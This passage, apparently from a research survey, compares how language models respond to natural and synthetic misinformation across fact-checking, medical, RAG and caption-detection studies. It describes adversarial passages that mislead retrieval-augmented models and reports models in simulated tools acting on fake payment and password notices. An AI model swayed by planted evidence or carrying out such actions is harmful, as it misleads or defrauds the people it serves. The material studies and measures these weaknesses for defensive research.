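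## Studies that gave the same models both kinds of text

The chatbots that mostly resisted fresh propaganda and the models that followed Reddit posts were different systems doing different tasks, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of a text's origin. A few research groups have given the same models both real and artificial text. The models usually responded differently to the two, but the direction of the difference varies between studies, and most of the gaps could have causes other than origin.

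### Web evidence and artificial evidence

Hagström and colleagues tested whether models use web pages the same way they use the synthetic passages in popular tests. They compared DRUID, their set of 5,490 pairs of fact-checked claims and evidence, with CounterFact's one-sentence items and ConflictQA's longer passages. They recast the synthetic items as claims with evidence so that the task was the same for all three datasets. The models labelled each claim "True", "False" or "None", once without the evidence and once with it.

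The models, task and scoring were the same, but the claims, topics and truth of the evidence differed. Because DRUID includes fact-checkers' own summaries and other accurate pages, the comparison is between real and synthetic evidence, which is broader than one between natural misinformation and synthetic falsehoods.

The texts differ in ways that could easily affect a model. CounterFact's evidence is much shorter and easier to read than DRUID's, shares more words with the claim, often repeats it verbatim and contains very few hedging words. ConflictQA is closer to real pages, but DRUID's claims and evidence are still longer and contain more hedging, and its evidence more often lacks names that appear in the claim. Synthetic evidence always supports or contradicts the claim, whereas half of DRUID's evidence does not settle it.

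Hagström and colleagues also measured how often evidence contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory. This happened with 97.4% of CounterFact's supporting evidence, 71.2% of ConflictQA's refuting evidence and 58.1% of DRUID's supporting evidence. They conclude that conflicts are less common in real use. However, the percentages cover different kinds of evidence, and 58.1% is still more than half. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that half of DRUID's evidence is inconclusive, so it cannot clearly contradict a model's answer.

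To measure how far evidence moves a model, they devised a score called ACU (accumulated context usage). It uses the probability that the model gives each of the three labels. Each change counts as a share of the largest change that was possible in that direction:

change, if the probability rises = (with evidence − without) ÷ (1 − without)

change, if the probability falls = (with evidence − without) ÷ without

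ACU = (change for the label the evidence favours − changes for the other two labels) ÷ 3

Suppose a claim states that a town has closed its last library, and a web page refutes it. The evidence favours "False".

| Label | Without the page | With the page | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 20% | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| False | 30% | 70% | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

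The contributions add up to 1.24, so ACU is 0.41. A model that became certain of "False" would score 1. If the page instead raised "True" to 80% and lowered "False" to 10%, ACU would be −0.39. Hagström and colleagues call this move away from the evidence "context-repulsion".

ACU's scaling can give weight to changes that would never affect an answer. A fall in "None" from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%.

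On the synthetic datasets, models followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. Refuting evidence often produced context-repulsion, in which a model moves away from the evidence it is given, and the effect was strongest on ConflictQA. On DRUID, context-repulsion was rare, but models also followed supporting evidence less closely than on the synthetic datasets. Tests that used only synthetic text would therefore have overestimated how readily models accept supporting evidence and how strongly they resist refuting evidence.

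The reasons may have more to do with these two datasets than with synthetic text in general. Llama 2 7B generated ConflictQA's claims, so refuting evidence contradicts what a related model had already learned. The CounterFact result is more puzzling, because its refuting evidence states the true fact. A sentence saying that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore should make a model more confident that he is not a citizen of Pakistan. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the artificial wording confuses the models, which predicted CounterFact's text much less well than text from the other two datasets.

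No single feature of the real evidence predicted ACU well. Overlap in wording between claim and evidence had the strongest link with ACU for ConflictQA's supporting evidence, but little link on DRUID. References to outside sources had little link with ACU on either dataset. Llama followed long refuting passages less closely, and both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. Fact-checking pages tend to be direct and assertive and to discuss the exact claim, so several features probably act together. A feature that has a clear effect when a researcher varies it alone can still predict little on the web, where other features vary too.

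Hagström and colleagues compared real and synthetic evidence on only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, which behaved very differently. The difference they found between the two kinds of evidence is informative about the datasets but is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

### Forum myths and invented medical advice

The largest comparison in medicine, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026), found a wide gap. It tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on three sets of text, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes. For the first set, physicians picked 140 pieces of misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums. For the second, two physicians added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge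 notes. The third consisted of simulated cases, 300 according to Mount Sinai.

The basic prompt asked a model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the falsehood 8.9% of the time in the forum posts and 46.1% in the discharge notes. They seldom accepted the falsehoods in the simulated cases.

The simulated cases were synthetic too, yet models accepted them at a low rate. If models simply found synthetic falsehoods more convincing, they should have readily accepted both these cases and the discharge notes. Something more specific must have made the discharge notes hard to judge.

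One possible explanation is the clinical style. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written". Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted the same false claims much less often in the casual style of a forum. But the physicians chose the myths from forums and invented the recommendations for the notes, so the two sets differ in content as well as style.

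The experiment also tested the effect of doctors' authority, which is only partly a matter of style. Adding a senior clinician's endorsement of the statement to the prompt raised average acceptance across the sets from 32% to 35%, but hardly changed it for the forum myths. One sentence of endorsement is a weaker signal than a whole document in a doctor's style, but this effect is tiny compared with the gap of 37 percentage points. The simulated cases are also medical text from physicians, so clinical style is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

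Familiarity could explain some of the difference. A myth that has circulated on forums has probably attracted corrections, which may be in a model's training data. A recommendation that a physician invented for the test has not circulated or been corrected in this way.

The invented recommendations in the discharge notes may also have been more plausible than the forum myths. Some forum posts recommended inserting garlic into the rectum or claimed that certain foods work as well as prescription blood thinners. The discharge notes recommended drinking cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. A hurried human reader might well miss some of these too. The physicians had picked the forum posts because they recognised them as misinformation, which probably favoured blatant examples.

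Finally, the models may have rejected forum posts because of their style, regardless of their content. The University of Nebraska Medical Center notes that all the texts contained fabricated medical information, so a model that flagged every informal post would have scored very well. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no falsehoods because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Telling the models that many people agreed with a statement lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. That fits the idea that models have learned to discount claims that carry the usual signs of a rumour, but measuring how often they reject accurate forum posts would require testing them on true ones.

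Swapping the claims between formats would test these explanations. If style is responsible, a forum myth should become more convincing when a physician rewrites it as a line in a discharge note, and the advice about cold milk should become less convincing as a forum post. If familiarity or plausibility is responsible, the swap should make little difference. The published comparison did not include this swap.

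The averages also combine models that performed very differently. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, so its gap between notes and posts was probably much smaller than 37 points.

### Misconceptions as the only context

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* reports the opposite gap, with lower accuracy on natural misinformation than on synthetic falsehoods. Its Epi-Scale benchmark has 2,250 items from three standard question and claim sets, each with a passage that Gemini 2.5 Flash altered. With an ordinary RAG prompt, the same model answered 63.0% of these items correctly. Its accuracy was 15.0% on 500 TruthfulQA questions, each given with the most common misconception as the only context.

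The 48-point difference does not show that real misconceptions are that much more misleading than synthetic edits. Gemini scored only 44.7% on the Epi-Scale items with no passage, so the altered passages helped it on balance. These passages often changed one premise and left other evidence for the right answer in place, whereas each misconception directly stated a wrong answer, with no surrounding text to suggest a better one.

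The TruthfulQA run also has no version without context, so a flip rate can't be calculated from it. But another result suggests that Gemini knew many of the answers and followed the context when given the ordinary prompt. Its accuracy on the misconceptions rose from 15.0% to 62.0% with a longer prompt that told it to state what the context implied, give its own answer, check whether the two conflicted, find the faulty premise and then decide.

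The difference in task helps explain why models rarely accepted forum myths in the medical test but gave so few right answers after reading popular misconceptions in the RAG test. The medical prompt asked them to look for errors, whereas the RAG prompt gave them a text to answer from. The subjects and models also differ, but the task could easily account for much of the contrast, since changing only the instruction has had large effects in tests with synthetic passages.

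Three Claude models also took the Epi-Scale test and scored between 76.0% and 79.4% with the ordinary prompt. They may have done better than Gemini partly because Gemini had written the false passages. They did not take the TruthfulQA version, so the gap between the two kinds of text was measured in only one model.

### Invented notices and real scams

A model that doubts a text may still act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured both responses.

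Models first rated how credible texts were on a seven-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B rated credible news 2.18 points higher than false claims from fact-checkers' archives, and Gemma 2 27B rated it 2.09 points higher. When the same two models compared genuine public information with narratives written by other models, the gaps were only 0.38 and 0.61 points, so synthetic misinformation seemed far harder to spot.

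The researchers then checked whether the generated narratives were false. Two annotators examined 150 of them and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A judging model had selected the narratives for seeming credible and worth sharing. Since most were accurate, the tested models had good reason to trust them, and the two small gaps are little evidence that synthetic misinformation is especially difficult for models.

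For their main experiment, Kanaan and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write deliberately false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, and used 196 of them. They compared these with 204 real attacks, 104 from fact-checkers' archives and 100 scam text messages. Five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, rated each text, then received a user's request and simulated tools for actions such as making payments and sending messages. The researchers counted how often a model carried out the harmful action.

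The two kinds of text produced similar harmful rates. The rate for the constructed notices was 5 points lower than for the fact-checked attacks (95% confidence interval: 11 lower to 1 higher) and 1 point higher than for the scam messages (4 lower to 7 higher). Differences of a few points remain possible, but a gap as wide as the one between forum posts and discharge notes is very unlikely in this setting.

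However, the test may not have been able to show much of a difference, because four of the five models acted on 72% to 99% of the constructed notices when the user asked for the action directly. When users only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. The real attacks also had to be adapted to the simulated tools, and only 30 of the 50 fact-checked claims that people inspected contained a concrete instruction.

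Models rated the constructed notices as more credible than the fact-checked attacks (by 0.25 points) and the scam messages (by 1.06 points), but did not act on the notices significantly more often. Measuring only the ratings would therefore have shown a difference between synthetic and real text that did not carry over to behaviour.

Another way to study origin is to make all the evidence synthetic and vary the claims. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 at first recognised 95.3% of the hardest false claims as misinformation. Fabricated evidence lowered this to 38.8%, and four more rounds of refining the evidence lowered it to 24.6%. The same method significantly reduced models' accuracy on realistic misinformation. Models therefore seem to have little protection against evidence tailored to support a false claim, even when the claim is realistic, but this result does not show how they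 respond to evidence written by people.

### Harmful web pages and machine-made versions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched test. It covers health questions and uses pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. Harmful pages contradict the medical consensus, for example on whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. One collection has 27 general health questions and 175 harmful pages, and the other has 22 COVID-19 questions and 121 harmful pages.

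The researchers added six kinds of machine-made text on the same questions. Some were new versions of the harmful pages, some were helpful pages with their facts inverted, and others were new texts. Six models answered each question with one document at a time, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. The table shows the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions for two of the six models.

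| Document supplied | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page, as its author wrote it | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
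| Helpful page, facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New text, modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| New text, modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| New text, from the question and the wrong answer only | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health was 37.7% with real harmful pages, which is in the middle of the 4.4% to 62.9% range for the synthetic kinds. The method of making a synthetic falsehood therefore mattered more than whether it was synthetic. A researcher could have used this collection to make natural misinformation look either more or less dangerous than synthetic misinformation by choosing which synthetic texts to compare it with.

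The most surprising result is that the rewritten pages misled models less than the originals, even though they kept the same harmful position. This held in every comparison, across all six models, both collections and three ways of wording the question. With neutral questions, accuracy was 10 to 24 points higher with the rewritten pages than with the originals. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewritten and paraphrased pages inherit the limitations of existing harmful material and may sound less natural. This could explain why they misled models less than newly written texts did, but it hardly explains why they misled less than the pages they came from, unless the rewriting itself made them less convincing. The rewriting model may have softened some claims.

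The samples also differ slightly. The collection contains one rewrite for every helpful page, so the general-health set has 229 rewrites and 175 original harmful pages, and some questions count for more in one average than in the other. This could affect the size of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain why the gap runs in the same direction in all 36 comparisons.

The newly written texts had an obvious advantage because the language model that wrote them was given the exact question and the wrong answer to support. A person who writes a web page about supplements has other aims and may touch on the question only in passing. How directly a text addresses the question could explain much of the difference. It probably also explains much of why machine-written disinformation harmed fact-checking systems more than news articles on the same subjects did.

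Pages with inverted facts most closely resemble the edited passages in many benchmarks. They lowered accuracy more than real harmful pages did for five of the six models on general health, but less for all six on COVID-19. Which kind lowered accuracy more therefore depended on the topic, even with the same models and editing method.

Models resisted all the false texts better when the topic was COVID-19. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 70.3% of the time after reading a harmful page about COVID-19, compared with 37.7% for general health, which includes obscure remedies such as toothpaste for pimples. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained models harder against COVID-19 misinformation because it attracted so much attention. This fits the explanation that models reject well-known forum myths because their training data included the corrections. But the COVID-19 pages came from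 news sites and the others from the wider web, so the two sets differ in source as well as topic. With only 49 questions in all, a few unusual ones could also shift the results.

### The same story in different words

To compare texts with the same meaning, Chen and Shu had ChatGPT rewrite false news stories written by people. Models from 2023 then judged whether each version was factual. The table shows how often GPT-4 recognised a story as false when it answered without reasoning first.

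| Version of the story | Politics | COVID-19 | Celebrity news |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a person wrote it | 48.6% | 52.7% | 3.8% |
| Paraphrased | 41.7% | 47.3% | 4.6% |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 34.8% | 46.5% | 5.3% |
| Written anew from its opening sentences | 22.0% | 27.5% | 5.1% |

The machine versions of the politics and COVID-19 stories were harder for GPT-4 to recognise, and human judges also found the political ones harder. GPT-4 recognised so few of the celebrity stories in any version that the small differences between versions mean little. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on political stories but did not close it, with GPT-4 recognising 62.6% of the originals and 53.6% of the more convincing rewrites.

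The paraphrases match the original stories most closely, because ChatGPT had instructions not to change the content. The versions written from a few opening sentences match least, because ChatGPT had to invent the rest, so their low detection rates may reflect new details as much as a new style. Every story in the comparison was false, so the results also leave open whether GPT-4 became worse at distinguishing true stories from false ones or was just more likely to label polished prose as true.

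These results seem to contradict the health experiment, where rewriting made harmful pages less misleading. The difference may come partly from the instructions, since Chen and Shu asked for a serious, calm and informative style that would make the story more convincing. The tasks also differ. Chen and Shu asked models to classify a story, while the health experiment asked them to answer a question after reading a page. A calm rewrite might be harder to recognize as false and still make a weaker case for a wrong answer. Nobody has tested this by using the same rewrites in both tasks.

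Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, came close to isolating the effect of human versus machine authorship. They paid 104 crowd workers to falsify about 2,000 Wikipedia passages and had the language model BART falsify the same passages. Both sets are synthetic, because the workers also wrote theirs for a test. The data, released as ContraQA, can therefore be used to compare human and machine wording, but not natural and synthetic misinformation.

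When the researchers added the false passages to a searchable collection, the share of exact answers from the reading model DeBERTaV3 fell from 62.3% to 58.2% with the human edits and to 48.7% with BART's replacements of names and numbers. However, BART had produced about ten false versions of each passage, and each worker only one. A fairer test placed the true passage beside one human version and two machine versions. Most of the wrong answers came from the machine versions, but two of the three false passages would account for most of the errors even if all three were equally misleading. The safest conclusion is that the human edits were not clearly more misleading.

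Pan and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which mostly ask for names, dates and similar facts. A program can falsify such facts by replacing a phrase. People made subtler changes, such as turning "every day" into "every day but Sunday", but few questions depended on them. The models also answered by copying from a passage, so the test cannot show whether a chatbot would keep a true answer it had learned in training.

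### Direction and size of the differences

The table lists the comparisons by what they measured. A larger effect for synthetic text means that the synthetic text swayed or misled models more than text from outside the laboratory did, or that models found it harder to recognise as false.

| Study | What it compared | Direction and size | Main differences besides origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues | Evidence from the web and from two synthetic sets | Synthetic support moved models more, but synthetic refutation often pushed them away | Claims, length, clarity and truth of the evidence |
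| Omar and colleagues | Forum myths and invented advice in real notes | Synthetic larger: 46.1% accepted, against 8.9% | Style, familiarity and plausibility of the claims |
| *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* | Popular misconceptions and edited passages | Synthetic smaller: 63.0% correct, against 15.0% | Questions, and true evidence left in the edited passages |
| Kanaan and colleagues, actions | Constructed notices and real attacks | No significant difference: −5 and +1 points | Topics, and adaptation of the real attacks |
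| Amirshahi and colleagues, rewrites | Harmful pages and machine rewrites | Synthetic smaller: accuracy 10 to 24 points higher | Weight of each question, and possibly softened claims |
| Amirshahi and colleagues, new texts | Harmful pages and texts written from the wrong answer | Synthetic larger: accuracy 33 to 51 points lower | How directly the text addresses the question |
| Chen and Shu, paraphrases | False stories and paraphrases, with GPT-4 | Synthetic larger on politics and COVID-19: 5 to 7 points fewer recognised | Prompted style, and no true stories |
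| Pan and colleagues | Human and machine edits made for a test | No clear human advantage | Both kinds synthetic, and two machine versions for each human one |

The direction of the difference between natural and synthetic text depends heavily on which synthetic text a researcher chooses and what the model has to do with it. Length, directness, familiarity and the instruction to the model are all plausible causes, and most of these studies changed several of them at once.

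### A matched experiment

A better test would start with false documents that people wrote for their own purposes, each of which supports a specific wrong answer. The researchers would keep only questions that a model reliably answers correctly without a document. They would then make three further versions of each document:

| | Claim already in circulation | Claim invented for the test |
|---|---|---|
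| Human wording | The original document | The original, with a paid writer replacing its false claim |
| Model wording | A model's version of the original | A model's version of the document with the invented claim |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of wording, and comparing the two columns the effect of the claim's history. Only the original would be natural misinformation. People who did not know which version they were reading would rate how plausible each claim was and how directly the text supported it. The researchers could then match the versions on both ratings and on length.

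Each document would also need two controls, a true counterpart and an irrelevant text of the same length. The models would answer the question in one run and look for errors in another, because the medical and RAG results suggest that the task may matter as much as the text. Including some claims that spread only after a model's training ended would test whether familiarity with a claim protects the model.

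Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the flip rate is around 40%, comparing two separate sets of questions would take roughly 400 questions per set for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,500 per set for a 5-point difference. Using the same questions for every version should reduce these numbers. The main difficulty would be finding enough suitable originals, because much natural misinformation never states a wrong answer that a model could repeat.

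## Whether gains on synthetic falsehoods carry over to real claims

Synthetic falsehoods are easy to make in large numbers, so researchers use them to both train and test models. Training on them could make models better at resisting real misinformation, even if models respond differently to the two kinds. The evidence is mixed and comes mainly from fact-checking and from answering questions with supplied text.

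### Claims written from Wikipedia

FEVER, for years the standard dataset for training fact-checking systems, consists of 185,445 claims written for it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018, *FEVER*) gave annotators random sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims that each stated one fact. The annotators then altered these claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or a dissimilar thing. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, decided whether Wikipedia supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information to decide.

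One false claim made in this way is "Telemundo is an English-language television network". A system can refute it by finding the page that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network.

In trials for FEVER, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to discourage this. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) describes earlier research showing that even then, negation was so closely tied to the label "refuted" that a system given only the claims did as well as one also given the evidence. A system that learns this shortcut can score well on FEVER without checking any evidence, but the shortcut is unlikely to help with a rumour that wasn't made by negating a true sentence.

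### Claims that nothing yet refutes

FEVER's false claims are also unusual because a page that contradicts them normally already exists. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that real misinformation often appears before anyone has published evidence against it. Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. If this were true, journalists would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

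A program that compares claims with evidence has trouble doing this. It can use a page about vaccine ingredients as evidence against the shark claim only if it can identify that the claim rests on a belief about ingredients, which the claim does not mention.

To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles for 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam web pages, and sorted the rest by the main way fact-checkers had refuted them.

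| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning behind it was wrong | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 | 1.3% |

A system that has learned from FEVER to look for a contradicting page could therefore have found one for only about a quarter of these claims. With 75 claims, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and some claims could have gone in more than one row. But the share would have to be far higher for FEVER's false claims to be typical.

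The argument applies most clearly to the systems of 2022, which matched a claim against retrieved text. A current chatbot can run several searches and look for a claim's origin, as fact-checkers do. It can also count a lack of reports as evidence against a claim, since the deaths of half a million sharks, for example, would probably have been reported. Both methods give less certain results than finding a contradiction, and a test made of altered Wikipedia sentences gives a model little practice in either.

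Even a test on real claims can be unrealistic if its evidence comes from after the fact-check. Glockner and colleagues examined ten datasets of real misinformation and found none whose evidence was both sufficient to justify the verdict and free of material that appeared only after the fact-check. In MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence from Google searches, they detected such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32. Only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check.

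After training on the data, BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted PolitiFact's rating correctly for 59.3% of claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without. The two groups of claims had different mixes of ratings, but leaked evidence also helped when Glockner and colleagues tested the same claims with and without it. So a good score on real claims may mean only that a system can recognise a published verdict, which would not help with a new rumour.

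### Claims taken from fact-checkers

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* to avoid these faults. They collected 4,568 claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organizations. Annotators first added any context a claim needed, such as the country in "we have 21 million unemployed". They then broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages published before the claim. A new annotator gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If it differed from the first annotator's verdict, two others repeated the work, and the researchers dropped claims that still produced disagreement.

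This procedure probably removed some of the hardest claims. The date limit is also only approximate, since around 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites.

AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. One example is a 2020 claim that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions had fallen between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. No single altered fact makes this claim misleading, so FEVER's procedure probably wouldn't produce one like it.

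Models need evidence to do well on these claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on AVeriTeC's development set, where GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of claims without evidence. InFact, which uses the same model with a collection of web articles, reached 72.4%. But 61.0% of the claims in this set are refuted, because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims to check. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence, so the gain from evidence is more informative than either score alone.

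### Results from the shared tasks

The FEVER workshop holds regular competitions, called shared tasks, in which teams submit systems to be scored on the same hidden claims. The recent ones use real claims. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence matches enough of what the annotators found.

| Year | Claims | Winning score | Baseline | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
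| 2024 | Text | 63% | Not comparable | Large commercial models allowed, evidence scored by word overlap |
| 2025 | Text | 33.2% | 20.2% | Open models on one graphics processor, about a minute per claim |
| 2026 | Text with images | 54.5% | 11.4% | Commercial models allowed, lower threshold for evidence |

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the winning score for 2024. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that limited computing power, used newer claims and replaced the word-overlap measure with a language model that compares the facts in the evidence, so the lower winning score in 2025 does not mean that systems got worse. The 2025 winner, CTU AIC, used the open model Qwen3-14B.

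Finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty. In a check on 20 claims, searching the web for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with questions written by a model found it for 9, and searching with annotators' questions found it for 16. For the competition, the organizers gave every team a collection of pages. They had built it with many search queries, including some based on the annotators' questions and answers, and had added the annotators' evidence. A system in use would have to find such pages without this help.

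The scoring was strict, however, so some systems may have received no credit for correct verdicts that they reached using different but sound evidence. People who rated a sample of the retrieved evidence found almost 80% of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, but said that about 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence.

Scores also varied with the kind of claim. The seven teams averaged 16% on claims about numbers and 30% on claims about events or properties. No team scored above 10% on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". These verdicts are rare, so ignoring them and favouring "refuted" lowered a team's score only slightly.

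The 2026 competition used claims that combine text and images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that all six teams beat the baseline. The winner, HUMANE, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the runner-up used Gemini 3 Pro and scored 53.7%. HUMANE scored zero on claims without enough evidence. It did better on the 22 claims from after January 2025, when its model's training data ended, than on the 330 older ones (72.7% against 53.3%). The size of this gap is very uncertain with only 22 newer claims, but it gives no sign that HUMANE relied on memorized verdicts.

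Cao and colleagues warn that scores on synthetic image-text datasets may not reliably predict performance on real claims. This can't be confirmed from the competitions, because they include no synthetic claims. An earlier study of image captions did compare the two.

### Training on mismatched captions

A common form of misinformation pairs a real photograph with a false caption. For example, a 2015 photograph of a littered field at the Glastonbury music festival circulated as the aftermath of Greta Thunberg's speech there in June 2022. In *Synthetic Misinformers*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors trained on artificial examples could recognise such cases.

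Researchers made false pairs from news photographs and captions in two ways. One method pairs a photograph with the caption of another photograph, chosen at random or for its similarity. The other keeps the photograph but swaps names, places or dates in its caption, a form of entity substitution. They trained the same kind of detector on each dataset and tested it on 850 false pairs from Snopes and 850 true pairs from news sites, so guessing would score 50%.

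Three of the training sets were versions of NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of mismatched pairs that look plausible. For these, Papadopoulos and colleagues also report accuracy on synthetic test pairs made in the same way.

| Version of NewsCLIPings | Accuracy, synthetic pairs | Accuracy, real pairs | False pairs caught, synthetic | False pairs caught, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mixture | 77.1% | 54.1% | 75.6% | 55.3% |
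| Matched by similar captions | 84.1% | 53.7% | 80.8% | 41.3% |
| Matched by image and caption | 81.0% | 55.4% | 77.3% | 26.2% |

The detectors lost most of their ability when tested on real pairs instead of synthetic ones. The detector with the highest synthetic accuracy had the lowest real accuracy, though the real scores are too close to rank reliably. The best result for a detector that used both image and caption came from combining mismatched photographs with swapped names, but it was only 58.1%.

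Detectors trained on captions with swapped names also seem to have learned cues from the wording. When the names came from random captions on the same topic, a detector that saw only the caption scored 58.5% on real pairs, while one that also saw the photograph scored 55.7%, even though the task is supposed to require both. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the swaps create patterns in the text that make the photograph seem less important, but the real test pairs may also contain clues in their wording.

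This is direct evidence of poor transfer, but it does not show that real training data would have worked better, because none of the detectors compared was trained on real misinformation. The detectors also could not search the web. A photograph of a littered field looks much the same whether it was taken in 2015 or 2022, so training on photographs and captions may never be enough to catch the Glastonbury claim. An earlier result of 88% on the same real pairs depended on giving the system a second caption, which often explained why the first was false. Glockner and colleagues found the same kind of leak in MultiFC.

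### Techniques that change how models use a passage

Developers can also change how strongly a model relies on supplied text. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven techniques for doing this on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. Some change the prompt or train the model further, while others adjust the model's internal workings or how it chooses its next word. Several are meant to make models follow a passage more closely, and others to stop irrelevant text from distracting them.

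The models received passages from three datasets. CounterFact supplies single sentences with a swapped fact, Natural Questions supplies Wikipedia passages, and DRUID supplies web evidence about fact-checked claims. Hagström and colleagues sorted the passages into three types. "Gold" passages support the right answer, "conflicting" ones contradict the model's memory, and irrelevant ones do not help with the question. They scored each answer with a measure called binary context utilisation (BCU):

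BCU for a gold or conflicting passage = 1 if the model gives the answer that the passage supports, otherwise 0

BCU for an irrelevant passage = 1 if the model gives the same answer as it did without the passage, otherwise 0

Suppose a model has learned that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and reads a sentence that places his birth in France. Its BCU is 1 if it answers "France" and 0 if it answers "Hawaii". If the sentence is about something else, its BCU is 1 if it still answers "Hawaii". A technique's gain is the average BCU with the technique minus the average without it.

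Choosing a better prompt brought every model's score on CounterFact's conflicting sentences to between 92.8% and 100%. The table shows how the same technique changed four models' scores on conflicting passages from all three datasets.

| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5% → 99.6% | 43.9% → 43.9% | 9.4% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 4.9% → 95.3% | 59.9% → 59.9% | 43.2% → 48.7% |
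| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 100.0% | 54.7% → 47.0% | 51.8% → 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% → 95.6% | 54.2% → 49.2% | 47.0% → 60.7% |

GPT-4.1 gained 70 points on CounterFact and 14 on DRUID but lost 5 on Natural Questions. Further training and one of the internal adjustments also produced nearly perfect CounterFact scores for some models, without comparable gains on the other two datasets. Hagström and colleagues conclude that results on simple synthetic data make such techniques look better than they are.

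The starting prompts explain part of the contrast. The default prompt for CounterFact was only an unfinished sentence, while the prompts for the other datasets already included instructions and worked examples. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the techniques may have helped so much on CounterFact because they made up for a poor prompt. If so, judging a technique by CounterFact alone would still be a problem, but more because of the test's set-up than its artificial text.

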